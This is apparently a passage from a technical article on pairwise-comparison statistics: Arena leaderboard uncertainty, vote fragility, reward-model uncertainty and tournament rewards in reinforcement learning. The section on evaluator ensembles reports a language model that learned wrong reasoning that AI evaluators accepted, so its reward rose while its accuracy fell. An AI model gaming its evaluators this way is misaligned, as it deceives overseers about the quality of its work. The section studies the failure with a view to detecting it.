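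Joint refitting trains one reward model on the old and new comparisons and rescores all responses. This puts their scores on a single model's scale, but the offsets between prompts remain arbitrary, and old thresholds have to be set again. If the judges have changed, the model learns a blend of their standards unless it receives information about who judged each pair.

Normalising on a fixed set of responses means subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. This corrects a shift or stretch that affects all prompts equally, but not shifts that differ between prompts, like those in the table.

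None of these methods detects the third kind of drift if all the fixed responses are old, because the rewards for those responses can stay the same while the rewards for new kinds of responses become misleading. To detect it, people have to compare the language model's current responses with the references, and the developer has to check whether the reward margins still predict people's choices.

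Researchers have tried versions of all three methods in training. For InstructGPT in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that responses written by people averaged zero. That year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models about once a week on a mixture of old and new comparisons, and people preferred the resulting assistants. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues subtracted a reference reward for each prompt and then limited the benefit of very high rewards, which improved training. These experiments support using the methods to train language models, but they did not test whether a fixed threshold keeps its meaning when a developer replaces the reward model.

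## How uncertain are the scores and rankings?

Scores can change even when nothing drifts, because another batch of votes would give slightly different results. In the first section's example, A beat B in 8 of 10 comparisons, which put A 1.38 logits ahead. A different ten comparisons might have given A 6 or 9 wins. The standard error measures how much the fitted margin would typically vary between such batches.

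### Two ways to compute an interval

The usual formula for standard errors starts from the information in each comparison, $p(1-p)$, as in the earlier section on connectivity. It gives standard errors of 0.67 logits for A's lead over B, 0.61 for B's lead over C and 0.75 for A's lead over C. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so A's lead over B is between 0.07 and 2.69 logits. B's lead over C is between −0.36 and 2.04, so C may be the better response.

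These are errors in the margins between scores. If C's score is fixed at zero, it has no error and A's score has an error of 0.75. If A's score is fixed at zero instead, the two errors swap.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A computer draws 30 comparisons at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the fitted margins form the interval. This works poorly with so few comparisons. About 4% of the draws contain none of A's three losses, so A's fitted score is infinite in those draws, which makes the upper end of the interval infinite. With thousands of votes per item, the two methods usually agree closely.

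### How Arena computes its scores

According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), replacing running Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit made the leaderboard's ratings much more stable. The leaderboard, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, used the bootstrap for its intervals until July 2025. Arena then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Formulas of this type have the form

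$$\text{Var}(\hat s) \approx H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_n w_n\, p_n(1-p_n)\, x_n x_n^\top, \qquad G = \sum_n w_n^2\, (y_n - p_n)^2\, x_n x_n^\top$$

For vote $n$, $x_n$ has a 1 for one model, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The result is $y_n$, the predicted result is $p_n$ and the weight is $w_n$. One model's score stays fixed so that $H$ has an inverse. If all the weights are 1 and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, $G$ is about equal to $H$, so the formula reduces to the usual $H^{-1}$.

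Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of comparison occurs, which widens the intervals. Suppose a model has 900 votes against one opponent and 100 against another, and the weights make the two opponents count equally. Its average win rate is then only as precise as one from 360 equally weighted votes.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current leaderboard policy, overstates the effect of reweighting when it says that the scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. If Bradley–Terry is correct, uneven sampling doesn't bias a fit to many comparisons, even without reweighting. If it is wrong, no set of scores can match every pair's win rate, and weighting all pairs equally only keeps the sampling rates from affecting how the fit balances the errors. In the earlier 70% cycle, equal weights would give all three models the same score,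 although each clearly beats another.

### From scores to ranks

A narrow interval for a score can still leave the rank very uncertain if many models have similar scores. Since November 2025, Arena has therefore published two figures. The raw rank is the model's place when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit;
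- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, comes with an example based on votes released in July 2025. Applying the rule to its ten highest-rated models gives these spreads for the first four:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
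| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2–9 |

The o3 model has the narrowest interval of the last three but the widest rank spread, because it sits in a crowd.

Arena treats models with overlapping rank spreads as tied, which is cautious for any one pair. The March preview leads o3 by 18.5 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that lead is 8.8 points, so the lead is significant by an ordinary test even though the intervals overlap. But a rank depends on many intervals at once, so a rank spread isn't a 95% interval for the rank. If ten independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true score, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses.

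### What the intervals leave out

An interval estimates where a score would settle with more votes of the same kind. It doesn't include the error from using the wrong model. In the earlier example of a cycle, more votes only made the misleading scores look more precise. The type of formula Arena uses still gives valid intervals for the best-fitting scores when the model is wrong, but it can't measure how far those scores are from the true preferences.

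The interval also doesn't account for unrepresentative prompts. If visitors ask mostly about coding, more votes will make the score a more precise measure of coding ability, but not of how well a model gives legal advice.

The formulas also assume that votes are independent, but one person may cast many votes with the same tastes. If each voter casts 20 votes and any two votes from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is 1.4 times the reported one. Resampling whole voters in the bootstrap, instead of single votes, would account for this correlation. Repeated prompts cause a similar problem, so Arena limits how many votes it keeps for the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

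Ties can instead make the usual standard error too large. For the earlier pair with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.20 logits when ties count as half-wins. Calculating it from the actual spread of results gives 0.16, because results that include half-wins vary less than wins and losses alone.

Siavash Ameli and colleagues proposed a broader statistical model in 2025 that gives ties their own probability and allows models' performances to be correlated. Two versions of one model, for example, may do well and badly on the same prompts. In a Thurstone-style model, the chance that A beats B is

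$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B - 2c_{AB}}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance of each model's performance and $c_{AB}$ is their covariance. With both variances at 1 and a margin of 0.5, A wins 64% of the time if the performances are independent, but 79% if their correlation is 0.8. A fit that ignores the correlation would mistake this consistency for a larger difference in quality. The drawback is that fifty models have 1,225 covariances, which takes far more data than fifty scores or some simplifying structure.

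### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top-ranked model. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 human votes was enough. In another, where an AI judge had chosen the winners, it took 9 of 49,938.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. The researchers instead estimated how much each vote supports the leader $i$ over a rival $j$. Removing vote $n$ changes the margin by about

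$$-(e_i - e_j)^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n)$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 for model $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The effect is greatest for surprising results that involve one of the two models. The researchers ranked the votes by this estimate, removed the most influential ones and refitted all the scores. The refit confirms every change of leader that they report. The search can still miss a small set of votes that matter only in combination, so the true minimum may be lower.

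In both human votes, the second-placed model lost to a much weaker one. In one, the voter preferred an incomplete answer about packaging Python code to a detailed guide. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, predicted that most users would have chosen the other answer in both cases. The votes may therefore be mistakes, although one more AI prediction doesn't prove it.

The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Suppose two models have 5,000 votes each, with average information of 0.2 per vote. Removing one loss in a comparison that a model had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by 0.17 Elo points, and removing two raises it by 0.33. The standard error of the margin between the models is 7.8 points, more than twenty times the effect of removing both losses, so a lead that two votes can reverse was already too small to trust.

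Removing the 94 most damaging upsets, less than 1% of the two models' votes, would erase even a lead of two standard errors (about 16 points). For a lead of a given number of standard errors, the share of votes that must be removed to erase it shrinks as the dataset grows, so a tiny percentage is not in itself a sign of bad data.

Other tests by Huang and colleagues support this reading. Without the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they removed a random 1% of the human votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, random removal never changed the leader. But removing 17 selected games out of 109,892 was enough to change the leader in historical NBA results. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

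Ranks based on intervals are less fragile but can also change abruptly. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models shared first place, because a tie can depend on a slight overlap between two intervals.

### Adding, reversing and removing

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. On the same 57,477 votes, changing the leader took 3 reversals, 5 removals or 9 additions. Huang and colleagues had changed it with only 2 removals, so these counts are upper limits on the minimum needed, and they depend on the search method and the details of the fit.

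They also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models must overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Deleting the most influential model, which took part in 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. This supports Arena's practice of keeping retired models in the fit.

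### The best of 27 variants

The calculations so far assume that every model's score is published, whether high or low. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants on Arena and could choose to publish only the best. They counted 27 variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

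The highest of several noisy scores is biased upward, even if each score is unbiased. If $n$ equally good variants have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$, the highest score is too high by $c_n s$ on average, where $c_n$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for fifty. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

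Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer among 27 variants then scores about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is luck. If the company chose the variant after 3,000 votes and Arena pools these with 9,000 new ones, about a quarter of the bias from luck remains. Discarding the votes used for the choice would remove it entirely.

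Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with noise. This is correct, but with errors of about 11 points each, publishing the better of two identical copies still adds 6 points on average.

The main dispute is about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple formula above gives about 14. Either figure is small compared with the claimed 100 points but enough to reorder closely matched models.

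Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had stressed in an earlier reply that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the problem, because companies can choose which variant to release after seeing the scores. The current policy still lets companies test several variants privately. The "preliminary" label on the released model's score warns readers about the bias but doesn't remove it.

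### Unequal sampling

The other main charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while a model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in at most 3.3%. At those rates, the Reka model's standard error would be about three times as large. The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

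Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. In its policy, Arena now describes sampling as typically uniform, with adjustments, and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes and no ties, the 95% interval extends at least 21 points above and below a model's score.

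Reweighting can correct the scores for unequal sampling, but it can't supply the missing votes or undo the advantage of seeing more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on Arena itself.

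### How sure is a reward model?

Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models built from millions of user votes to rank language models, according to its *Product Changelog*. Scoring more responses makes the average reward more precise but doesn't correct the reward model's own errors.

An ordinary reward model outputs a single number without any measure of its uncertainty. A predicted win rate of 50% may mean that the model has learned that two responses are equally good, or that its training data contained nothing like them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) adds that the standard training labels make this worse, because they record a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically, as a win.

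An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of small output layers on one shared network, trained from different random starting points. The spread of their rewards estimates the uncertainty. Dropout produces a similar spread from one model by switching off random parts of it on each pass.

Per-prompt offsets can distort this method's estimates. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives two responses to a prompt 3 and 1, and another gives them −2 and −4. The standard deviation of each response's reward is 3.5, although both members give the same margin of 2. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four uncertainty methods, therefore uses a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero in its ensembles. Measuring the spread of the margins is a more direct remedy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured the spread of both margins and single rewards, using ten output layers on one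 frozen Gemma 2B model.

A Bayesian linear head keeps a range of plausible weights for the features of a response. If $\Delta z$ is the difference between two responses' embeddings, the standard error of their margin is

$$\sqrt{\Delta z^\top H^{-1} \Delta z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{training pairs}} p(1-p)\,\Delta z\,\Delta z^\top + \lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. This is the leaderboard formula with embeddings in place of model names. The uncertainty is large when few training pairs differed in the same features. But if the embedding doesn't register a factual error at all, the formula can report high confidence in a wrong reward.

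Other reward models, like the distributional model in the earlier section on disagreement, predict a variance for each response. That variance mostly reflects how much raters disagree, so it can be small where the model has little data and large where the model correctly predicts a split vote.

### Does the uncertainty pick out wrong rewards?

*RewardUQ* counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals didn't overlap, then checked how often confident predictions were wrong. It tested dropout, a Bayesian head and two kinds of ensemble on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble of small output layers when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the underlying network frozen did much better when that network had already been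 trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The predicted win rates were fairly well calibrated, with average errors below 10 percentage points. This is encouraging for ordinary pairs, but the researchers didn't use the reward models to train a language model. Training can produce responses unlike those in any benchmark, and the uncertainty estimates are most needed for those responses.

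In one such experiment, agreement between evaluators was misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems, with rewards from several AI evaluators. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator.

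Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this can happen. Suppose $J$ evaluators have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

provided that the evaluators share the same offset for each prompt. For ten evaluators with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

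| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

As the errors become more alike, the ensemble becomes less accurate while its members agree more. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of evaluators is only as accurate as two independent ones. High correlations are plausible because, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes, developers often fine-tune all the members from the same base model. If ten output layers share one frozen network, for example, none of them can use information that the network doesn't represent.

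The evaluators' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every evaluator overrates confident-sounding answers by 2 points, the scores look the same as if those answers really were 2 points better. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer or a careful human judgment. That measure has errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that a single outside measure's errors look just like an error shared by all the evaluators. They propose using two measures whose errors are unrelated, for example an exact checker and a judge that isn't one of the evaluators. Two closely related language models wouldn't work, because they may well make the same mistakes.

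## Can small tournaments replace a global score in training?

Group-normalised reinforcement learning only requires telling apart a handful of responses to the same prompt. A reward model scores each response on a scale meant for every prompt, which introduces errors and uncertainty. A developer can instead have an AI judge rank the handful directly. But comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 comparisons per prompt, so researchers have tried small tournaments that need fewer.

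### When the grades are mostly noise

Having the judge grade each response separately would take even less computation. This works early in training, when the responses differ a lot. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the language model improves, its responses become more alike and the grades crowd into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge graded the same responses repeatedly, one response's grade varied about as much between runs as the grades varied between responses.

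Group normalisation then amplifies the noise, because it divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response. Suppose the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, real differences account for 92% of the variance in grades. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.02, they account for 31%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall size in both cases, so the model changes just as much when most of the variance comes from noise.

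Ranking doesn't remove this problem, because eight equally good responses still get ranks from first to eighth. It helps only if comparisons separate close responses better than grades do. With the noise above, grading puts two responses that differ by 0.02 in the right order 68% of the time. In the first section, a judge picked the better of two responses with tied grades in 78.5% of cases, which is some evidence that comparisons can do better. Averaging several grades per response would also reduce the noise, unless the judge gives the same coarse grade every time.

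### Five formats for eight responses

Zhang and colleagues trained language models to plan trips using tools such as map search and navigation. Their judge read two responses at a time, including the reasoning and tool calls, and gave each a score. It scored each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, so each comparison below takes two judge calls.

A round robin compares every response with every other, so eight responses require 28 comparisons. Each response's share of wins determines its rank.

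Anchor-based ranking ranks eight responses with seven comparisons. The model writes one response, the anchor, by always choosing the most likely next word, and writes the other seven with more randomness. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor once, and its scores determine the ranking. This is the star design from the section on connectivity, so the judge never compares two of the seven directly.

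Seeded single elimination uses the anchor-based ranking to set up a knockout. The first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, with the top two seeds kept apart until the final. The knockout needs seven more comparisons, for a total of 14. Responses that lose in the same round are ranked by their accumulated scores.

The seeding matters because a knockout gives second place to the losing finalist, which may not be the second-best response. In a random draw of eight, the best two have a 43% chance of meeting before the final. If they meet in the first round, the second-best can finish no higher than fifth.

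Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a response after its second loss. This also takes 14 comparisons.

In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs responses that have the same record so far. Three rounds of four comparisons make 12 in total. Total wins determine the ranking, and the number of wins by a response's opponents breaks ties.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with each format and tested it on 250 travel requests. Two AI judges compared its responses with reference responses from strong commercial models. The last column leaves out one of the five types of request, searches for nearby places:

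| Format | Comparisons | Mean win rate | Mean without place search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% | 24.5% |

Before this training, the model won 16.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that seeded single elimination nearly matches a round robin with far fewer comparisons. That conclusion depends heavily on place search, where seeded single elimination reached 69.9% and anchor-based ranking 41.3%. On the other four types, all five formats did about equally well, with seeded single elimination slightly behind the rest. Each type had only 50 test requests, so the results support using a format with few comparisons but are weak evidence for choosing a particular one.

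Group size made a clearer difference. With seeded single elimination, the mean win rate rose from 20.8% with two responses per prompt to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one good plan. Sixteen responses need 30 comparisons in this format and 120 in a round robin, so using a format with fewer comparisons can make a larger group practical.

Models trained with two standard algorithms on separate grades reached 16.4% and 17.2%, hardly better than the starting model. The judge saw the reasoning and tool calls in the tournaments but graded only the final answers, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparing answers instead of grading them. The test also covered the reasoning, and one of its two judges was the model that had judged the tournaments. Across the travel test and a second test on research tasks, the AI verdicts agreed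 with people's 73.9% of the time.

### From rank to reward

Whatever the format, ArenaRL converts ranks to rewards in the same way. With ranks numbered from 0 for the best to $N-1$ for the worst,

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

For eight responses, the rewards run from 1 to 0 in steps of one seventh. Group normalisation turns them into advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the top four and the negatives of those numbers, in reverse order, for the bottom four. Training therefore makes the top half more likely and the bottom half less likely, with the largest changes at the two ends.

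### Repeating the tournament

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the seeding with repetition. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web and write research reports. For each question, the model wrote eight reports, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged them against criteria written for that question.

One version of their method is a knockout between pairs, which takes seven judge calls. In the other, which takes three, the judge picks two winners from each group of four and then two from the four that remain. A report earns one point for each round it wins. Because the draw is random, the researchers run several tournaments and add up the points. They then rescale the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and add a separate reward for following the required format.

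The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after one and two passes through the training data:

| Tournaments per question | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
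| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

After the second pass, the best setting reached 55.09. Comparing every pair reached 50.57, and GDPO, the best method based on separate grades, reached 50.71. But four of the ten settings scored below both baselines. More repeats also don't steadily improve the results, as they should if they only averaged out noise.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the best of the ten settings probably leads partly by luck. The ten second-pass scores average 51.8, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If all ten settings were equally good and scores varied that much between runs by chance, the best would beat the average by about 4.8 points, more than the actual gap of 3.3. The settings' average lead over the baselines, about 1 point, is therefore a more cautious estimate of the gain than the best setting's lead of more than 4.

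Qwen2.5-72B also did this evaluation, which favours methods that learn that judge's preferences well. Yang and colleagues therefore had a different model re-evaluate the first-pass results for the version with groups of four, which gives better evidence that the method works. Models trained with one to four tournaments per question scored 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the model trained by comparing every pair. Both judges scored the model trained with three tournaments per question clearly lower than those trained with two or four, so the dip isn't specific to one judge, but it may still be chance variation in a single training run.

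It is odd that a few random tournaments could beat a full set of comparisons, which contains more information. One possible reason is that tournament points also change the shape of the reward. The table gives the advantages for eight responses when the judge makes no mistakes:

| Method | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins over all pairs | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
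| Points from many knockouts between pairs | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| Points from many tournaments in fours | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.49 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

The knockout between pairs mostly reinforces the best response, because only the winner collects points in every round. With groups of four, the best two responses share most of the reinforcement. Applying the same distribution of rewards to a ranking based on all 28 comparisons would show whether this difference explains the result.

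Tournaments also save less time than you would expect from the number of judge calls. Training took about 11 hours with separate grades, 68 hours with three knockouts per question and 89 hours with every pair compared. Even a single knockout, which uses one call fewer than separate grading, took 60 hours. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and later rounds must wait for earlier ones.

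### What a rank leaves out

Suppose one of eight responses is good and the other seven are equally bad. Accurate grades would give the good one an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A ranking has to put the seven bad responses in some order, so three of them land in the top half and get positive advantages. Training then makes those three more likely, although they are no better than the four it makes less likely. Averaging over many tournaments reduces this error, because the seven bad responses would get more similar scores.

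Ranks also don't show whether the whole group is good or bad. If all eight travel plans exceed the budget, the best of them still gets a reward of 1. Losing this information makes little difference to the training step, because group normalisation would remove the average of separate grades anyway. But filtering responses by reward also requires an absolute check, such as a program that adds up the costs.

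The reward also can't show whether training is working. In ArenaRL, the average reward is always 0.5, however good the responses become. Yang and colleagues' average can change, but they warn that it doesn't measure progress, because each response competes with others from the same changing model. They judged progress on a separate benchmark. ArenaRL's anchor doesn't solve this problem as a fixed reference response would, because the current model writes the anchor, so it improves along with the other responses.

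A tournament can replace a global score in the training step because that step uses only the differences between responses in the same group. It can't score a new response without opponents, and if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

### Sparse comparisons, then a score

Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025), in *zELO*, use comparisons within small groups to train a model that scores items one at a time. The items are documents that a search engine has found for a query, and the model, called a reranker, puts the most relevant ones first. The method has four steps:

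1. Three large language models judge one random pair of documents for each of 112,000 queries, and a small model learns to predict their average verdict.
2. The small model compares selected pairs among the 100 documents for each query.
3. A Thurstone fit turns these comparisons into a score for each document.
4. The reranker learns to predict the score from the query and the document alone.

The large models judge only one pair per query to keep costs down. The small model makes the other comparisons, but comparing all 4,950 pairs for every query would still take too much computation. The researchers therefore arrange the 100 documents in four random rings and compare each document with its two neighbours in each ring. A single ring connects the documents poorly, as the section on connectivity explained, but several random rings together connect them well. In their tests, this recovered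 the scores from a full set of comparisons faster than random pairs, a bipartite design or choosing the most evenly matched pairs.

Four rings give each document eight comparisons, for a total of 400, or about 8% of all pairs. *Pairwise Preference*, a page by ZeroEntropy, the company behind the method, describes four comparisons per document, for a total of 200, or about 4% of pairs. Both sources give the share as 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of ten or more. The ZeroEntropy page also states that any two documents are at most two comparisons apart. This is impossible with four comparisons each, because two steps reach at most 16 of the other 99 documents.

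The resulting reranker beat competitors from Cohere and Salesforce in all six subject areas tested. Those competitors were finished products trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the scoring method.

### Lining up scores across queries

The zero point for each query is again arbitrary, and the paper sets it by making each query's scores sum to zero. The best document still gets a high score if none of them answers the query, and the weakest still gets a low score if all 100 are useful.

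Such per-prompt offsets don't affect an ordinary reward model's training, because its loss depends only on margins. The reranker is trained to reproduce the scores themselves, so the offsets matter. It receives one document at a time, but the score it must predict depends on 99 others that aren't in its input.

ZeroEntropy's *Improving Retrieval with ELO Scores* (2025) adds a step to deal with this. The judges also compare across queries, deciding which of two documents is more relevant to its own query. The fit then includes an offset $b$ for each query:

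$$P(\text{document } i \text{ for query } q \text{ beats document } j \text{ for query } q') = \sigma\big((b_q + s_i) - (b_{q'} + s_j)\big)$$

This is the direct remedy from the section on reward models, and it has the same weakness. The company calls these comparisons "apples-to-oranges" and found them much noisier than ordinary ones, so the judges needed special prompts to agree often.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, avoid comparing across queries. Their judge compares documents within each query and also checks every document against the same five yes/no criteria, such as whether it directly answers the question. If $s_i$ is a document's Bradley–Terry score for query $q$, the chance that it meets criterion $c$ is

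$$\sigma\big(\gamma_c\,(\tau_q s_i + \alpha_q - \beta_c)\big)$$

$\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\gamma_c$ sets how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for all queries. Each query also has its own $\alpha_q$, which shifts its scores, and $\tau_q$, which stretches them. The comparisons still determine the order within each query, so the yes/no answers can be coarse.

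For the criterion about answering directly, $\gamma_c$ is 1.16 and $\beta_c$ is 0.71. Suppose the best documents for two queries both score 2, and $\tau_q$ is 1 for both. If $\alpha_q$ is 0 for the first query, its best document has an 82% chance of answering directly. If $\alpha_q$ is −3 for the second, its best document has only a 12% chance, which shows that it is only the best of a bad group.

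Schmidt and colleagues checked the method against grades from 46 people who didn't know the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after this adjustment. The stretch $\tau_q$ also varied about threefold between queries, so if they had corrected only the offsets, the same margin would still have meant different things for different queries. They used the scores to evaluate search systems. Using the method on a language model's responses would require criteria that suit many kinds of prompts, and training could teach the model to satisfy those criteria without improving in other ways.

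## When does a global score mislead about a single response?

A tournament ranks the responses to one prompt, but most published ratings average over thousands of prompts. On a leaderboard, a lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons. A model can get that lead by having a 64% chance of winning on every prompt, or by always winning on 64% of prompts and always losing on the rest.

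Repeating each comparison with new answers and new voters would distinguish the two cases, because the two results would agree 54% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose the margin between two models is normally distributed across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 logits. If the leader wins 64% of comparisons overall, the lower-rated model is still the better choice on about 32% of prompts.

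### A leaderboard for each prompt

Fixing this with a separate leaderboard for each topic would take too many votes. Database queries in SQL make up only 0.6% of prompts on Chatbot Arena, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Arena would have to collect at least 500,000 votes in total to get 3,000 about SQL.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, instead made each model's score depend on the prompt $z$:

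$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(\theta_A(z) - \theta_B(z)\big)$$

A language model trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes takes a prompt and outputs a score for each of 130 models. As in a reward model, shared features connect the votes, so votes on other programming questions help predict results on SQL.

The ordinary leaderboard predicted the winners of 41,507 new votes better than a coin toss. The best prompt-specific version improved on the ordinary one by several times that margin. It showed, for example, that OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at suspenseful horror stories.

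The researchers also built routers, which send each prompt to the model with the highest score for that prompt. In January 2025, the best of four routers scored 1389 on Arena, compared with 1364 for the best single model it could choose. A 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53.6%, and some of it is probably luck. With 8,616 votes split among the four routers, picking the highest scorer would add about 8 points by chance even if all four were equally good. The gap between the best router and the best single model was larger, at 51 points, when each was scored on its weakest category.

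Arena's voters can also answer that both responses are bad. One version of the method uses these votes to fix the zero point, which ordinary comparisons leave arbitrary. It sets the probability of that answer at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_A(z)} + e^{\theta_B(z)}}$$

Voters reject both answers a third of the time when both models score 0 on a prompt, but only 6% of the time when both score 2. The scores therefore carry some information about absolute quality. However, the method doesn't use the text of the answers, so a model's good and bad answers to the same prompt get the same score.

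### One terrible answer counts as one loss

Suppose model A's answers are 1 point better than B's on 95% of prompts and 50 points worse on the other 5%. On average, A is 1.55 points worse. But A wins 95% of comparisons, which puts it 512 Elo points ahead.

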